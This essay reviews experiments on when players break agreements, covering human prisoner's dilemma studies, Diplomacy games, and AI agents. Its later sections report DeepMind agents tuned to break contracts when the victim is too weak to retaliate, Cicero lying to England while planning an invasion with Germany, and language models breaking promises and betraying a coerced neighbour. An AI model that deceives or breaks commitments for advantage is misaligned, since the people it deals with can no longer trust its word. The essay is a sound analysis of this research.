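In the last of four fixed rounds, students cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game. In the fourth round of the random games, when another round was still likely, they cooperated three times as often. Cooperation also differed in round 1, although students could expect the same number of rounds under either rule. They probably didn't overestimate the length of the random games, because in a separate test 93 per cent of students guessed the correct average or less.

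The gap widened as players gained experience. In the four-round games, cooperation over all rounds fell from 32 per cent in the first game to 21 per cent in the tenth. In the random games of the same average length, it went from 40 to 46 per cent, fluctuating considerably in between.

The students also responded to the payoffs much as Axelrod's condition predicts. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, with thresholds (T − R)/(T − P) of 0.54 and 0.45. With a continuation probability of one half, the threat of permanent retaliation can therefore support cooperation only in the second set. Both partners cooperated 3 per cent of the time with the first set and 19 per cent with the second.

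In the longer random games, cooperation fell from 46 per cent in round 1 to 25 per cent in round 7, although the expected number of remaining rounds stayed the same. Dal Bó attributes this partly to retaliation, since one defection tends to lead to more. Alliances in Diplomacy can therefore decay without any player thinking about how the game will end, so more fighting in 1907 than in 1903 is not by itself evidence of an endgame effect.

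### Defecting one round before the other player

Dal Bó's fixed games were too short to show how long before the end people start to defect. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, studied 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld, who each played 25 games of ten rounds. Each round paid each player 60 pfennigs if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 145 and the other player lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices by intercom and wrote down their reasons.

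Few pairs cooperated for long in the early games. In the last five games, 96 per cent of pairs cooperated from the start for at least four rounds and, once either player defected, never cooperated again. The students had to learn to cooperate before they discovered the advantage of ending cooperation. Selten and Stoecker count this gradual learning as evidence against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which rational players should follow the later pattern from the first game.

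Once the students had discovered the endgame, they began planning to defect earlier, on average in round 9.2 in the thirteenth game and in round 7.4 by the twenty-fifth. Suppose both players plan to defect in round 10. One who switches to round 9 gets 145 pfennigs in that round instead of 60, and still gets 10 in round 10. Moving one round ahead of the other player therefore gains 85 pfennigs, and the same is true at every earlier step. But moving too far ahead loses money. Against someone who would have cooperated to the end, a player gains 35 pfennigs by defecting in round 9 but loses 15 by defecting in round 8.

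Selten and Stoecker built a learning model on this balance. A student whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A student who defected first may plan to defect one round later, because the opponent might have waited longer to defect. When they simulated a very large population, nearly all defections settled in either the first three rounds or the last three. In one case, raising the probability of moving earlier from 0.264 to 0.265 switched the whole population from late defection to early. In a small group, the model always ends in complete defection, though this can take a very long time.

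The real groups also differed widely. The students played in separate groups of six without knowing it. In the last game, the average planned defection was in round 5.5 in one group and round 9 in another, though both groups had the same payoffs and the same ten rounds. Three students refused on principle ever to defect first. If small differences in habit have such large effects, two Diplomacy clubs with the same time limit could reasonably expect stabs at quite different points in the game.

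The averages are less reliable than they look because the opponent defected first in 198 of 621 cases, so nobody could observe when the student would have defected. The researchers relied on the student's written reasons in 84 of those cases and on an estimate in the other 114.

### Why experience seems to work in both directions

Andreoni and Miller (1993) ran a similar experiment and found the opposite trend. Over 20 ten-round games, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 to 5.5. To explain the conflicting results, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five older experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one at New York University, in which students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds.

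In both versions of the game, mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. A lone defector got 87 and the victim 5 in the hard version, and 63 and 22 in the easy one. In a hard game of eight rounds, a student who cooperates until betrayed earns 8 × 51 = 408 points with a partner who does the same, 48 more than the 87 + 7 × 39 = 360 from constant defection. Against a constant defector, the same student earns 34 points fewer than by defecting from the start. Trust is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner is cooperative is at least 34/(48 + 34), or 41 per cent.

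| Version | Trust needed to start cooperating | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions needed the same amount of trust. Students cooperated at similar rates in the first round of both, although one game was twice as long. This suggests that long games encourage cooperation because players have more to gain from it, not because they find it hard to reason backwards through eight rounds. In Diplomacy, an alliance with six turns left and a lot to conquer may be safer than one with ten turns left and nobody to attack.

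In the easy eight-round version, the average first defection came in round 5.3 in both halves of the experiment because two effects of experience cancelled each other out. Many beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on. The share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 57 per cent in the first game to 89 per cent in the last. The haphazard early defections disappeared, which pushed the average later. But among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier every ten games. Andreoni and Miller's data fit the same explanation.

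*Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) criticizes Selten and Stoecker's average for the round in which students planned to defect. The students included in that average changed from game to game, which could explain part of its drop from 9.2 to 7.4. The new experiment avoids this problem by using observed choices, and defection still gradually moved earlier.

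It is less certain that defection would eventually reach the first round. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned, then used those estimates to simulate many more games. After 1,000 simulated games of the easy eight-round version, more than 80 per cent still cooperated in the first round. In the other versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. They also describe an online experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. During the first week, first defections shifted to earlier rounds, but after that they mostly stopped shifting. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, although they earned considerably less money as a result.

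Most people seem to cooperate with later rounds in mind. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* finds that most cooperation in the repeated game is strategic, and that individuals tend to keep the same motive over time. Andreoni and Miller also found the most cooperation among students who had an even chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat, which supports the idea that it is worth cooperating with a partner who might be honest. Strategic cooperators have no reason to continue in the last round, so the steep drop in cooperation there is unsurprising.

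Embrey and colleagues review two further experiments with conditions close to those in Diplomacy. Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs of people decide together, and these teams defected earlier than individuals did. In their recorded discussions, the teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players react almost instantly and found far more cooperation, because a traitor gains little before the victim responds. Reactions in Diplomacy are slower, since a traitor always gets one full turn before the victim can respond.

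These experiments show that a known ending can produce betrayal even when there is no single winner and the players' strength doesn't change. They are less useful for predicting when betrayal will happen in Diplomacy. In Birsan's experience, tournament players turn cutthroat in the last two years, which are four of the fourteen turns in a game ending in 1907. Selten and Stoecker's experienced students planned to defect with between three and four of their ten rounds left. The similarity may be a coincidence, because a lone defector in the Bielefeld experiment gained the same 85 pfennigs in every round, whereas a Diplomacy player's temptation changes with the position.

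### Alliances in 249 online games

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 Diplomacy games from two online platforms, with about 145,000 messages between players, to find out whether an ally's messages show signs of a coming betrayal.

Niculae and colleagues identified friends and enemies from the players' orders. They counted supporting another player's unit as friendly, and invading a player's territory or supporting that player's enemy as hostile. They ignored ambiguous moves, such as two allies ordering units into the same empty province, which players sometimes do on purpose to keep it empty. A friendship counted as stable if it included at least two consecutive, reciprocated friendly acts, lasted at least three seasons, and had no gap of more than five seasons between acts. If such a friendship ended with at least two hostile acts, they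 called this a betrayal and labeled the player who attacked first the betrayer.

They then paired each betrayal with the most similar friendship that never ended in one, matching on how long the friendship had lasted and how many seasons into the game it was. Their sample included only betrayals the victim had not seen coming, and they used only messages sent before the last friendly act. Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than the other players did and planned less than their victims. A statistical model using such features predicted correctly in 57 per cent of seasons whether the friendship would end in betrayal, compared with 52 per cent by chance.

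On the project's website, *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!* reports no apparent difference between betrayer and victim when the betrayal is four or more seasons away. Just before it happens, the betrayer becomes more positive but less polite, and the victim makes more plans. Such late signs would fit both players who decide to stab only a season or two beforehand and players like Shoham, who planned a stab years ahead and meanwhile behaved exactly like a loyal ally.

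None of this measures when betrayals happen. Niculae and colleagues matched betrayals with lasting friendships by season, so their sample has similar numbers of each at every stage of the game. This made sense for a study of language, because the model could otherwise have scored well by using the date, but it removes the difference that a study of timing would look for. They also deliberately left out the players' positions on the map, so we can't tell from the 57 per cent whether betrayers were close to a solo.

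The paper gives one pair of figures from before the matching. A friendship that has lasted two seasons has a 35 per cent chance of ending, while allies who have helped each other for ten seasons or more have a 23 per cent chance of betrayal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that promises weaken as the game goes on, because a friendship's length is not the date, and two players can become allies in 1908. It is also unclear from the paper whether these are chances per season or over the rest of the game. If they cover the rest of the game, older friendships would look safer partly because they have fewer seasons left in which to fail.

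Sorting could produce the same pattern. Suppose 50 alliances have a 40 per cent chance of breaking each turn and another 50 have a 10 per cent chance. On the first turn, 25 of the 100 break. By the fourth turn, most of the less stable alliances have already broken, and only about 8 of the remaining 47 break, or 17 per cent. The rate has fallen by a third although no alliance has become more reliable. If every alliance also became somewhat less reliable as the end approached, sorting could hide the change.

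The definition of betrayal is another source of bias. It requires two hostile acts, so it excludes a player who takes one centre from an ally with a single attack on the last turn, even though a fixed ending should encourage such small final grabs. It also includes some attacks that broke no promise, such as those between allies who had openly agreed to end their alliance.

### Lies by year and by score

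Peskov, Cheng and colleagues identified lies in Diplomacy by asking the players who sent the messages. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), they collected 17,289 messages from 12 online games. Players wrote to each other through a program that delivered each message only after the sender had marked it as true or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. Players received at least $40 for finishing a game. The winner received another $24, which the survivors shared if the game was a draw, and the player whose lies fooled others most often received $10.

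In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used to train their models, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5 per cent. Recipients suspected nearly as many messages, but most of the ones they suspected were truthful. In two other games, recipients recognised only 42 of the 207 lies analysed. A player who lies in one message out of twenty can therefore expect most of those lies to work, and loses little credibility by waiting for an important occasion.

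Peskov and colleagues show the number of lies by year for only one game. In 1906 Italy lied to England before attacking it. By 1907 Italy looked too strong to contain, and the other players joined forces. Italy told them that it was outnumbered, could not win and wanted a five-way draw. The others believed Italy and expected the game to end that year. Italy attacked instead, and 1907 had more lies than any other year. The game went on until 1910, when the survivors shared the prize.

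This peak came three years before the game ended, so it may not be an endgame effect. It did coincide with an ending that Italy had invented, which made the other players less careful, but Italy's strength is at least as good an explanation. The count is also high partly because Italy made the same false offer separately to every opponent. A player with only one ally left to deceive could have done as much damage with far fewer messages.

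Peskov and colleagues gave some of their lie-detection models the difference in centres between sender and recipient, reasoning that a stronger player may feel freer to lie. A model with this information and the earlier messages in the conversation detected lies about as well as the human recipients did. This suggests that strength helps predict lying, but the result doesn't measure how much more often a player lies at 15 centres than at 8. Lies are also an imperfect measure of stabs, because some stabs follow a dozen false messages and others follow silence.

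### What a fair test of timing would need

Counting stabs by year is misleading because the number of alliances shrinks as players are eliminated or fall out. Suppose a collection of games contains 300 alliances in Fall 1902, and 30 of them end in a stab that turn. By Spring 1907 only 60 alliances remain, and 12 end in a stab that turn. There are fewer stabs, but the risk to each alliance has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The useful measure is therefore the number of stabs on a turn divided by the number of alliances intact when the turn began.

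Even this rate can't separate the causes, because in 1907 the players usually control more territory, their victims have fewer friends left to avenge them, and a solo win is closer. To separate the causes, a comparison has to change one condition and keep the others the same.

| Possible cause | What should differ | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Little time left | Turns before a known end | Position, scoring rule, whether players are anonymous |
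| A single winner | Whether a stab could lead to a solo | Turns left, scoring rule, whether players are anonymous |
| No lasting reputation | Whether later opponents can identify the stabber | Turns left, position, scoring rule |

"Position" has to include the two allies' centre counts, how many centres the best available attack would win, how many units the victim would keep, and who else could retaliate. The scoring rule matters just as much, because pooling games scored by centres with games scored by equal shares would mix players who had a motive for a last-turn grab with players who had none.

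Organisers could get much closer to a fair test by randomly assigning half the boards to end in 1907 and half in 1911, and announcing the final year only after Fall 1905. Until then, the two groups would be alike on average, so any difference in stabs during 1906 and 1907 would come from the announcement. Announcing the year at the start would make the positions diverge from the first turn, because players fight sooner in short games. But a later ending also gives a strong player more time to complete a solo. To isolate the effect of time, the comparison should concentrate on boards where nobody could reach 18 centres by either date, and use a scoring rule that still rewards extra centres.

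Such a test is feasible but would require many games. A researcher would need to observe about 700 alliance-turns (one alliance followed for one turn) in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the stab rate from 10 to 15 per cent. A board with three alliances supplies at most 12 alliance-turns over the four turns of 1906 and 1907, so each group would need at least 60 boards, and more in practice because one stab on a board often sets off others. Existing archives have enough games, but their players chose which kind of game to join, and those who prefer games with a deadline may also be more inclined to stab.

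Someone would also have to establish which attacks broke a promise. Peskov and colleagues' labels could help, if players marked their agreements as well as their lies. The record should also include failed attacks and opportunities that nobody took. Players who expect a stab on the last turn bring units home to guard against it, so in Fall 1907 two allies may leave each other nothing worth attacking. Their alliance will then count as having survived, although neither trusted the other.

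## When trained agents choose to break agreements

Computer players, usually called agents, make it easier to tell which attacks broke a promise, because a program can check their orders against the terms they agreed. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave agents a way to make agreements and then let some agents break them. The agents kept no memory of earlier games, so none had a lasting reputation to protect. The researchers could therefore change how agents reacted to a breach while keeping the rest of the game the same.

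The agents were first built to play No-Press Diplomacy, a version of the game without messages. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained two neural networks, first on records of human games and then on games the agents played against each other. One network generates plausible orders for a position. The other, the value network, estimates how well each player will finish, which is roughly that player's chance of winning. To choose its orders, an agent samples some candidates, simulates what the other players might do, and picks the candidate that leads to the best position on average. It simulates only one turn, so it relies on the value network to judge what follows.

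### Contracts that last one turn

A contract in this study limits the orders that two agents may give on the next turn. It might forbid Red to move from Ruhr to Burgundy, require Red to move from Piedmont to Marseilles, and require Green to move from Brest to Gascony. Each contract lapses after that turn, so two agents stay allied by renewing it. An agent that wants to leave can decline the next contract, but its partner will know this before choosing orders. An agent breaks its word only if it violates a contract in force. This definition of betrayal is narrower than the one human players use, since their stabs may break a promise made several game years earlier, but it leaves no doubt about whether there was a promise.

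Kramár and colleagues tested two ways of negotiating. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is a peace treaty for the coming turn. Neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or stay in a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The treaty takes effect if both sides propose it. An agent proposes a treaty when its simulations give a better result with the treaty than without. An agent can be at peace with several players at once.

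Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists exact orders for every unit on both sides. Each agent can offer one contract to every other player, then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both sides choose it, so an agent has at most one partner per turn. A greedy offer is therefore likely to lose to a fairer one from another player.

To compare deals, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which multiplies the two sides' gains over what they would expect without a deal. Suppose two agents each have a 10 per cent chance of winning without a deal. A deal that raises their chances to 16 and 11 per cent scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13 per cent scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the second is better. The estimate of what an agent would get without the deal includes any deal it could make with another player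 instead.

At first, all contracts were binding. Agents that could negotiate peace treaties won up to 56 per cent more often than agents that could not negotiate, and those that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often. Their advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate.

### What agents gain by breaking contracts

The researchers then added agents that could break their contracts. A Simple Deviator makes the same contracts as everyone else, but chooses its orders as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, and compares the best orders it can find that keep the contract with the best it can find overall. It breaks the contract if the unrestricted orders look even slightly better.

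Both types won more often than agents that always kept their contracts, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Like the traitor in Rosen's model, they benefited from an ally's help on the turn of the betrayal. When a contract specifies exact orders, a Conditional Deviator knows where each of its partner's units will go.

These agents looked for a profitable breach on every turn and usually found one early. They did so in a game with a single winner where nobody had a reputation, so those two conditions alone cannot explain why a player would wait until the end to break an agreement.

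### How sanctioning changed the results

In the simplest defence, agents called Binary Negotiators refused all further contracts with anyone who had broken one with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but deviators could still have an advantage when the game had few Binary Negotiators.

Sanctioning Agents went further and tried to make the traitor lose. Normally, an agent chooses the orders that maximise its own estimated value, V(own). After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent instead maximises

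V(own) − α × V(traitor)

for the rest of the game. The number α sets how much weight it gives to hurting the traitor. At α = 0 it plays as if nothing had happened, and at α = 1, the setting Kramár and colleagues used, lowering the traitor's chance of winning by one point is worth as much as raising its own by one. The invented figures below show how this can change its choice.

| Orders | Own chance | Traitor's chance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 |
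|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for itself | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| More harmful to the traitor | 17% | 22% | 0.17 | −0.05 |

At α = 1, the agent accepts a 3-point drop in its own chance to lower the traitor's by 8 points. It would do so at any α above 3/8.

When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Breaking contracts at every opportunity had gone from the best strategy in the experiment to a losing one, although the agents still had no memory of earlier games.

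Only the victim of a broken contract punished the player who broke it, and other agents that saw the breach carried on as before. The experiment therefore tested a weaker deterrent than punishment by every other player. But the victims always carried out the punishment, which human players often only threaten.

### How the Learned Deviator decides

A Conditional Deviator does badly against Sanctioning Agents partly because its value network learned from games without contracts, so its estimates leave out the punishment that follows a breach. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until a breach passes two tests.

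The first test measures the immediate gain from breaking a contract. The agent finds its best orders with and without its contracts' restrictions, as a Conditional Deviator does, and subtracts the estimated value of the restricted orders from that of the unrestricted ones. The difference, φ, must exceed a set threshold.

The second test measures how much the agent has to fear from retaliation. It looks at the position that would follow the breach and finds the strongest player it has a contract with. It then calculates

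ψ = min(V(partner), 1 − V(own) − V(partner)),

which is the smaller of the partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of everyone else except the deviator. This has to be below a second threshold. Three invented positions show what it picks out.

| Deviator's chance | Strongest partner's chance | Everyone else's chance | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
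| 50% | 45% | 5% | 5% |

In the second position, the partner is too weak to do much damage. In the third, the partner is strong but is also the deviator's only serious rival, so it would try to stop the deviator even without a breach. The sanctioning formula gives the same answer. If only two players can still win, their chances add up to 1, and at α = 1 the victim's score is V(own) − (1 − V(own)), or 2V(own) − 1. The orders that maximise V(own) also maximise this score, so a Sanctioning Agent plays exactly as it would have without the betrayal.

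The agent breaks the contract on the first turn when a breach passes both tests. From then on it behaves as a Conditional Deviator, since it has already provoked its victim.

The researchers set the two thresholds by trying a grid of values. They played more than 40,000 games for each pair, with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, and looked for the pair that won most often. Nothing else was learned, as the networks stayed fixed. The best pairs gave these results.

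| | Peace treaties | Exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Contracts honoured, over all games | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Games won, among those with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Win rate compared with a Sanctioning Agent's | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |

The agent kept nearly all its contracts, and its first breach usually came about four fifths of the way through the game or later. But the share of contracts it honoured makes it look safer than it was. An agent that makes three peace treaties a turn for 100 turns and breaks one of them has honoured 99.7 per cent, yet that one breach may decide the game.

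The agent won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with about one in seven for an average player. But it only broke contracts when its position was favourable, so it would have won many of those games anyway.

The Learned Deviator's overall advantage was tiny. An average player wins about 143 games in 1,000, and a player whose win rate is 1.7 per cent higher than each opponent's wins about 145. Over 40,000 games, the Learned Deviator would win about 83 more games than average with peace treaties and 49 more with exact orders, but luck alone typically changes the total by about 70. Choosing the best pair from a grid also favours pairs that happened to be lucky. The experiment gives good evidence that breaking contracts early and often is a mistake against Sanctioning Agents, but only weak evidence that a late breach is better than none.

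### Whether the clock played any part

Neither of the Learned Deviator's tests uses the date or the number of turns left. It broke agreements late in the game because that was when positions passed both tests. The time left could still have affected its decisions indirectly, if the value network had learned to value the same position differently near the end of a game.

That is unlikely, because the network isn't given the year. Anthony and colleagues list its inputs as the current board, the board at the last movement phase, the orders since then, the season, the power it is playing, and the number of units each player is due to build or remove. The season is the same in Fall 1905 and Fall 1935, so it doesn't reveal the year.

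The training games also had no approaching deadline for the network to learn from. After the first two years, each further year had a 5 per cent chance of ending the game in a draw. As long as nobody won, agents could expect 19 more years, whether the year was 1905 or 1925. In Axelrod's terms, the continuation probability stayed constant, and there was no last turn from which to begin backward induction.

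When testing their own agents, Anthony and colleagues stopped games after about 80 game years and split the point equally among the survivors. Even if Kramár and colleagues used the same limit, it would have affected few games, because 80 years contain at least 160 turns and the games with a breach lasted 101 or 110 turns on average.

These were very long games by human standards. If a turn means one round of movement orders, turn 82 falls in the forty-first game year. If retreats and builds also count, a year has up to five turns, and turn 82 falls in the seventeenth year at the earliest. James estimates that a typical solo win between human players takes 10 to 12 years.

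On average, 19 turns also remained after the first breach with peace treaties, and 17 with exact orders. Players who only wanted to escape retaliation would wait until the last turn or two, as the students in Dal Bó's and Selten and Stoecker's experiments tended to do. The Learned Deviator acted while its victims still had plenty of time to respond but few means of doing so, so late betrayal in Diplomacy doesn't require players to know when the game will end.

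The other possible reasons for waiting are harder to separate. The results can't show whether the agent was waiting for its own win to come within reach or for its victims to become weak, because ψ combines the two. An agent's chance of winning and its opponents' chances add up to 1, so ψ can never be more than half of 1 − V(own). The limit is 25 per cent when the agent has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and 5 per cent when it has a 90 per cent chance. A player close to a solo will therefore tend to pass the second test even if its opponents still have a lot of units.

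The training games' scoring also complicates the first test. When a game ended in a random draw, each player's score was its share of the centres on the board. Two allies and a third player at 12–12–10 would get 35, 35 and 29 per cent of the point, and an ally who took two centres from the other would get 41 per cent. Part of the gain that φ measures may therefore come from holding more centres rather than from a better chance of a solo.

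Kramár and colleagues were struck by how closely the Learned Deviator resembled people, who sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy itself encourages this, because it rewards an attack that the victim can't easily answer. For the human behavior, they cite the study by Niculae and colleagues, which can't show when betrayals usually happen. Shoham's play in the Care-Bear game is a closer match. The stab Shoham declined in 1905 would have passed the first test but failed the second, and Shoham waited two years for a position that passed both.

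### Why sanctioning might not last

Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is near, but not at, an equilibrium, because an agent could still gain by changing its behaviour in either of two ways.

A sanctioning agent that learned only from its own results might start breaking contracts, since the Learned Deviator did slightly better than the agents around it. It might also stop punishing traitors, because punishing them lowers its own chance of winning. In the example with α = 1, the victim gave up 3 points of its chance of winning after the damage was already done, and some of what the traitor lost went to players who had given up nothing. The agent would therefore tend to lower α. This matters little while breaches are rare, because agents seldom have to punish anyone. But each agent that starts breaking contracts makes the others lose more by sanctioning, and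 each agent that stops sanctioning makes it safer to break contracts. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a summary of the research by two members of the team, warns that cooperation could gradually erode in this way.

The 1.7 per cent may also understate the temptation to break agreements. The Learned Deviator could adjust only two thresholds, so a more flexible agent might find better moments to break a contract, or ways to weaken its partners first without breaking one. Anthony and colleagues found that their original agents, which played without messages, had serious weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. The best opponent they designed for this purpose won 48 per cent of its games against six copies of one of those agents.

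A near-equilibrium also doesn't show that agents would learn to cooperate. Kramár and colleagues wrote the negotiating and sanctioning rules by hand. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), an earlier experiment with a simpler game, agents had to learn from scratch whether to sign contracts that penalized breach. At first they acted at random, so signing usually led to a penalty, and they learned not to sign. The researchers had to occasionally force them to sign until they were able to keep their side of a contract.

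To make cooperation more stable, Kramár and colleagues suggest having agents play several games against the same opponents, or adding a reputation system or a court that could award compensation. Their results give an idea of how strong the first remedy could be. If six agents make exact-order contracts with each other but not with the seventh, and each of the six wins 2.49 times as often as the outsider, the outsider wins about 6 per cent of games. If it were included on equal terms, it would win about 14 per cent, so being left out of the contracts for one game reduces a player's chance of winning by 8 percentage points.

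A breach under the same protocol can't have been worth more than 52.6 percentage points, even if the Learned Deviator would have lost all those games without it. The true gain was probably much smaller, and seven games of exclusion would cancel even the maximum. But to exclude the traitor, the other players would have to recognise it and give up the contracts they could have made with it.

Four years later, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested how repeated dealings affected language-model agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary English. By default, the agents broke contracts when it was convenient. Incentives based on repetition made them break contracts less often, but they often earned substantially less as a result.

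## When language models break their promises

A language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text, can play Diplomacy and negotiate in ordinary English without any training on the game. Its training text probably includes advice about betraying people in the last round, so it could behave differently as the end of a game approaches even if nobody trained it to. Researchers can test this by changing what they tell the model about when the game will end.

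### Cicero's changing plans

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, describes Cicero, the first language-model program to play Diplomacy at a human level. A planner chose Cicero's orders, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Cicero's makers said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. When it promised support, it normally planned to give it. But the planner kept revising its plans and was not bound by earlier promises, so Cicero could break a sincere promise as soon as a better move appeared.

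*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) reports a game in which Cicero, playing France, promised England it would defend the North Sea after already agreeing with Germany to invade it. Cicero then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. It later said it had expected Russia to betray it first.

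Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and human players (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Cicero usually outplayed the humans through better tactics, but it was worse than they were at deception and persuasion.

### Counting broken promises

Later models could play without a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets ordinary language models play full games with negotiation. In the standard test, the model under study plays France against six copies of Devstral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and the game can last until 1925.

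To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o, another language model, as a judge. One copy picked out promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, it selected only the one it was most confident about. A second copy then read France's next orders and decided whether France had kept the promise. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. The table shows the percentage broken for each type. Promises of defence include non-aggression pacts.

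| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than other promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how keeping a promise can hurt them strategically, and break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that promises of support and joint attack are harder to keep. The judge counted a failure to act as a breach, and the game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of orders as invalid. If a second attempt also fails, the software makes the unit hold. A unit that holds will usually keep a promise of neutrality and break a promise of support, whatever the model intended.

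The instructions make support harder still. According to the prompts that Duffy and colleagues printed in a 2025 version of the paper, players get a list of their own units' legal moves but have to work out how to support another power's units. A support order must match the supported move exactly, so an honest but careless player will break many promises of support.

Part of the gap between the models comes from what they promised. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were for joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If both had made the same mix of promises, the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to roughly 11 to 14. Kimi K2 still looks less reliable, but eight games in one position against one weak opponent are a small sample.

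The judging adds further uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues compared three copies of GPT-4o, set to different levels of randomness, on 50 messages. The copies agreed 84 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.5. These figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about 68 per cent of messages. Because the copies are the same model, they could also agree on a mistake that a human judge would catch.

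The software already collects data that could help separate lies from blunders. Before writing orders, each player privately summarises the negotiations, lists the moves it has agreed to and states whether it intends to make them. A promise that a player privately planned to break is a lie, while breaking one it planned to keep is more likely to be an error. The published rates come only from comparing the public promises with the orders.

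### Whether these models betray late

Duffy and colleagues write that sophisticated betrayal timing emerges in language models without training, but they don't break down betrayal rates by year. Their games would be well suited to testing whether time matters by itself, because each player's prompt includes the last year of the game, 1925, and an instruction to control 18 supply centres, with no other result acceptable. If time does matter by itself, broken promises should become more common as 1925 approaches, even among players far from 18 centres.

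The scoring would complicate the result if players knew about it. A model's score is the number of years it survives plus its centre count, with an extra point for every year left if it wins early. If years count from 1900, a player with 17 centres at the end of 1925 scores 42, and one who reaches 18 that year scores only 43. A player who survives until then with a single centre scores 26, more than twice as much as one eliminated in 1910. The prompts ask for a solo and don't mention this score, so it may not have changed how models played. But a model can rank well without being good at winning outright.

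The players' ratings of each other provide indirect evidence of how having a single winner affects their behaviour. After each round of negotiation, every player rates its relationship with each of the others on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Almost every model rates the others much lower as it gains centres; Claude Opus 4 is the exception. The others' ratings of the growing power stay closer to neutral. Growing powers thus seem to turn against the others first, as one would expect if a solo win becomes more tempting as it gets closer. But centre counts usually rise as the game goes on, so the date could also explain the falling ratings, and a player can call someone an enemy without breaking a promise to them.

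One of the games shows a model betraying a weak neighbour long before the end. In Fall 1906, Kimi K2, playing France, threatened to attack Italy unless it withdrew two armies, and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps if it complied. Italy did everything France asked. France invaded anyway in Spring 1908, and described the attack in its private diary as preparation for further expansion. The game could have lasted up to 17 more years, so France had no approaching deadline to exploit. Like the Learned Deviator, it attacked a partner who could do little to retaliate, but it did so much earlier in the game.

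Kimi K2 was the victim when it faced a stronger model, o3. Playing Turkey, it agreed to give up Constantinople to o3, playing Russia, in return for a ceasefire. Russia took the city and moved on Ankara, and by Fall 1905 Turkey had no centres left. Duffy and colleagues chose these two games as illustrations, so the games can't show how common early betrayal is. In both, though, the difference in strength explains the attack better than the date does.

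Alliances may also have limited o3's score. In games with negotiation, it scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without negotiation, its lead was 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory.

### When a game may end after any round

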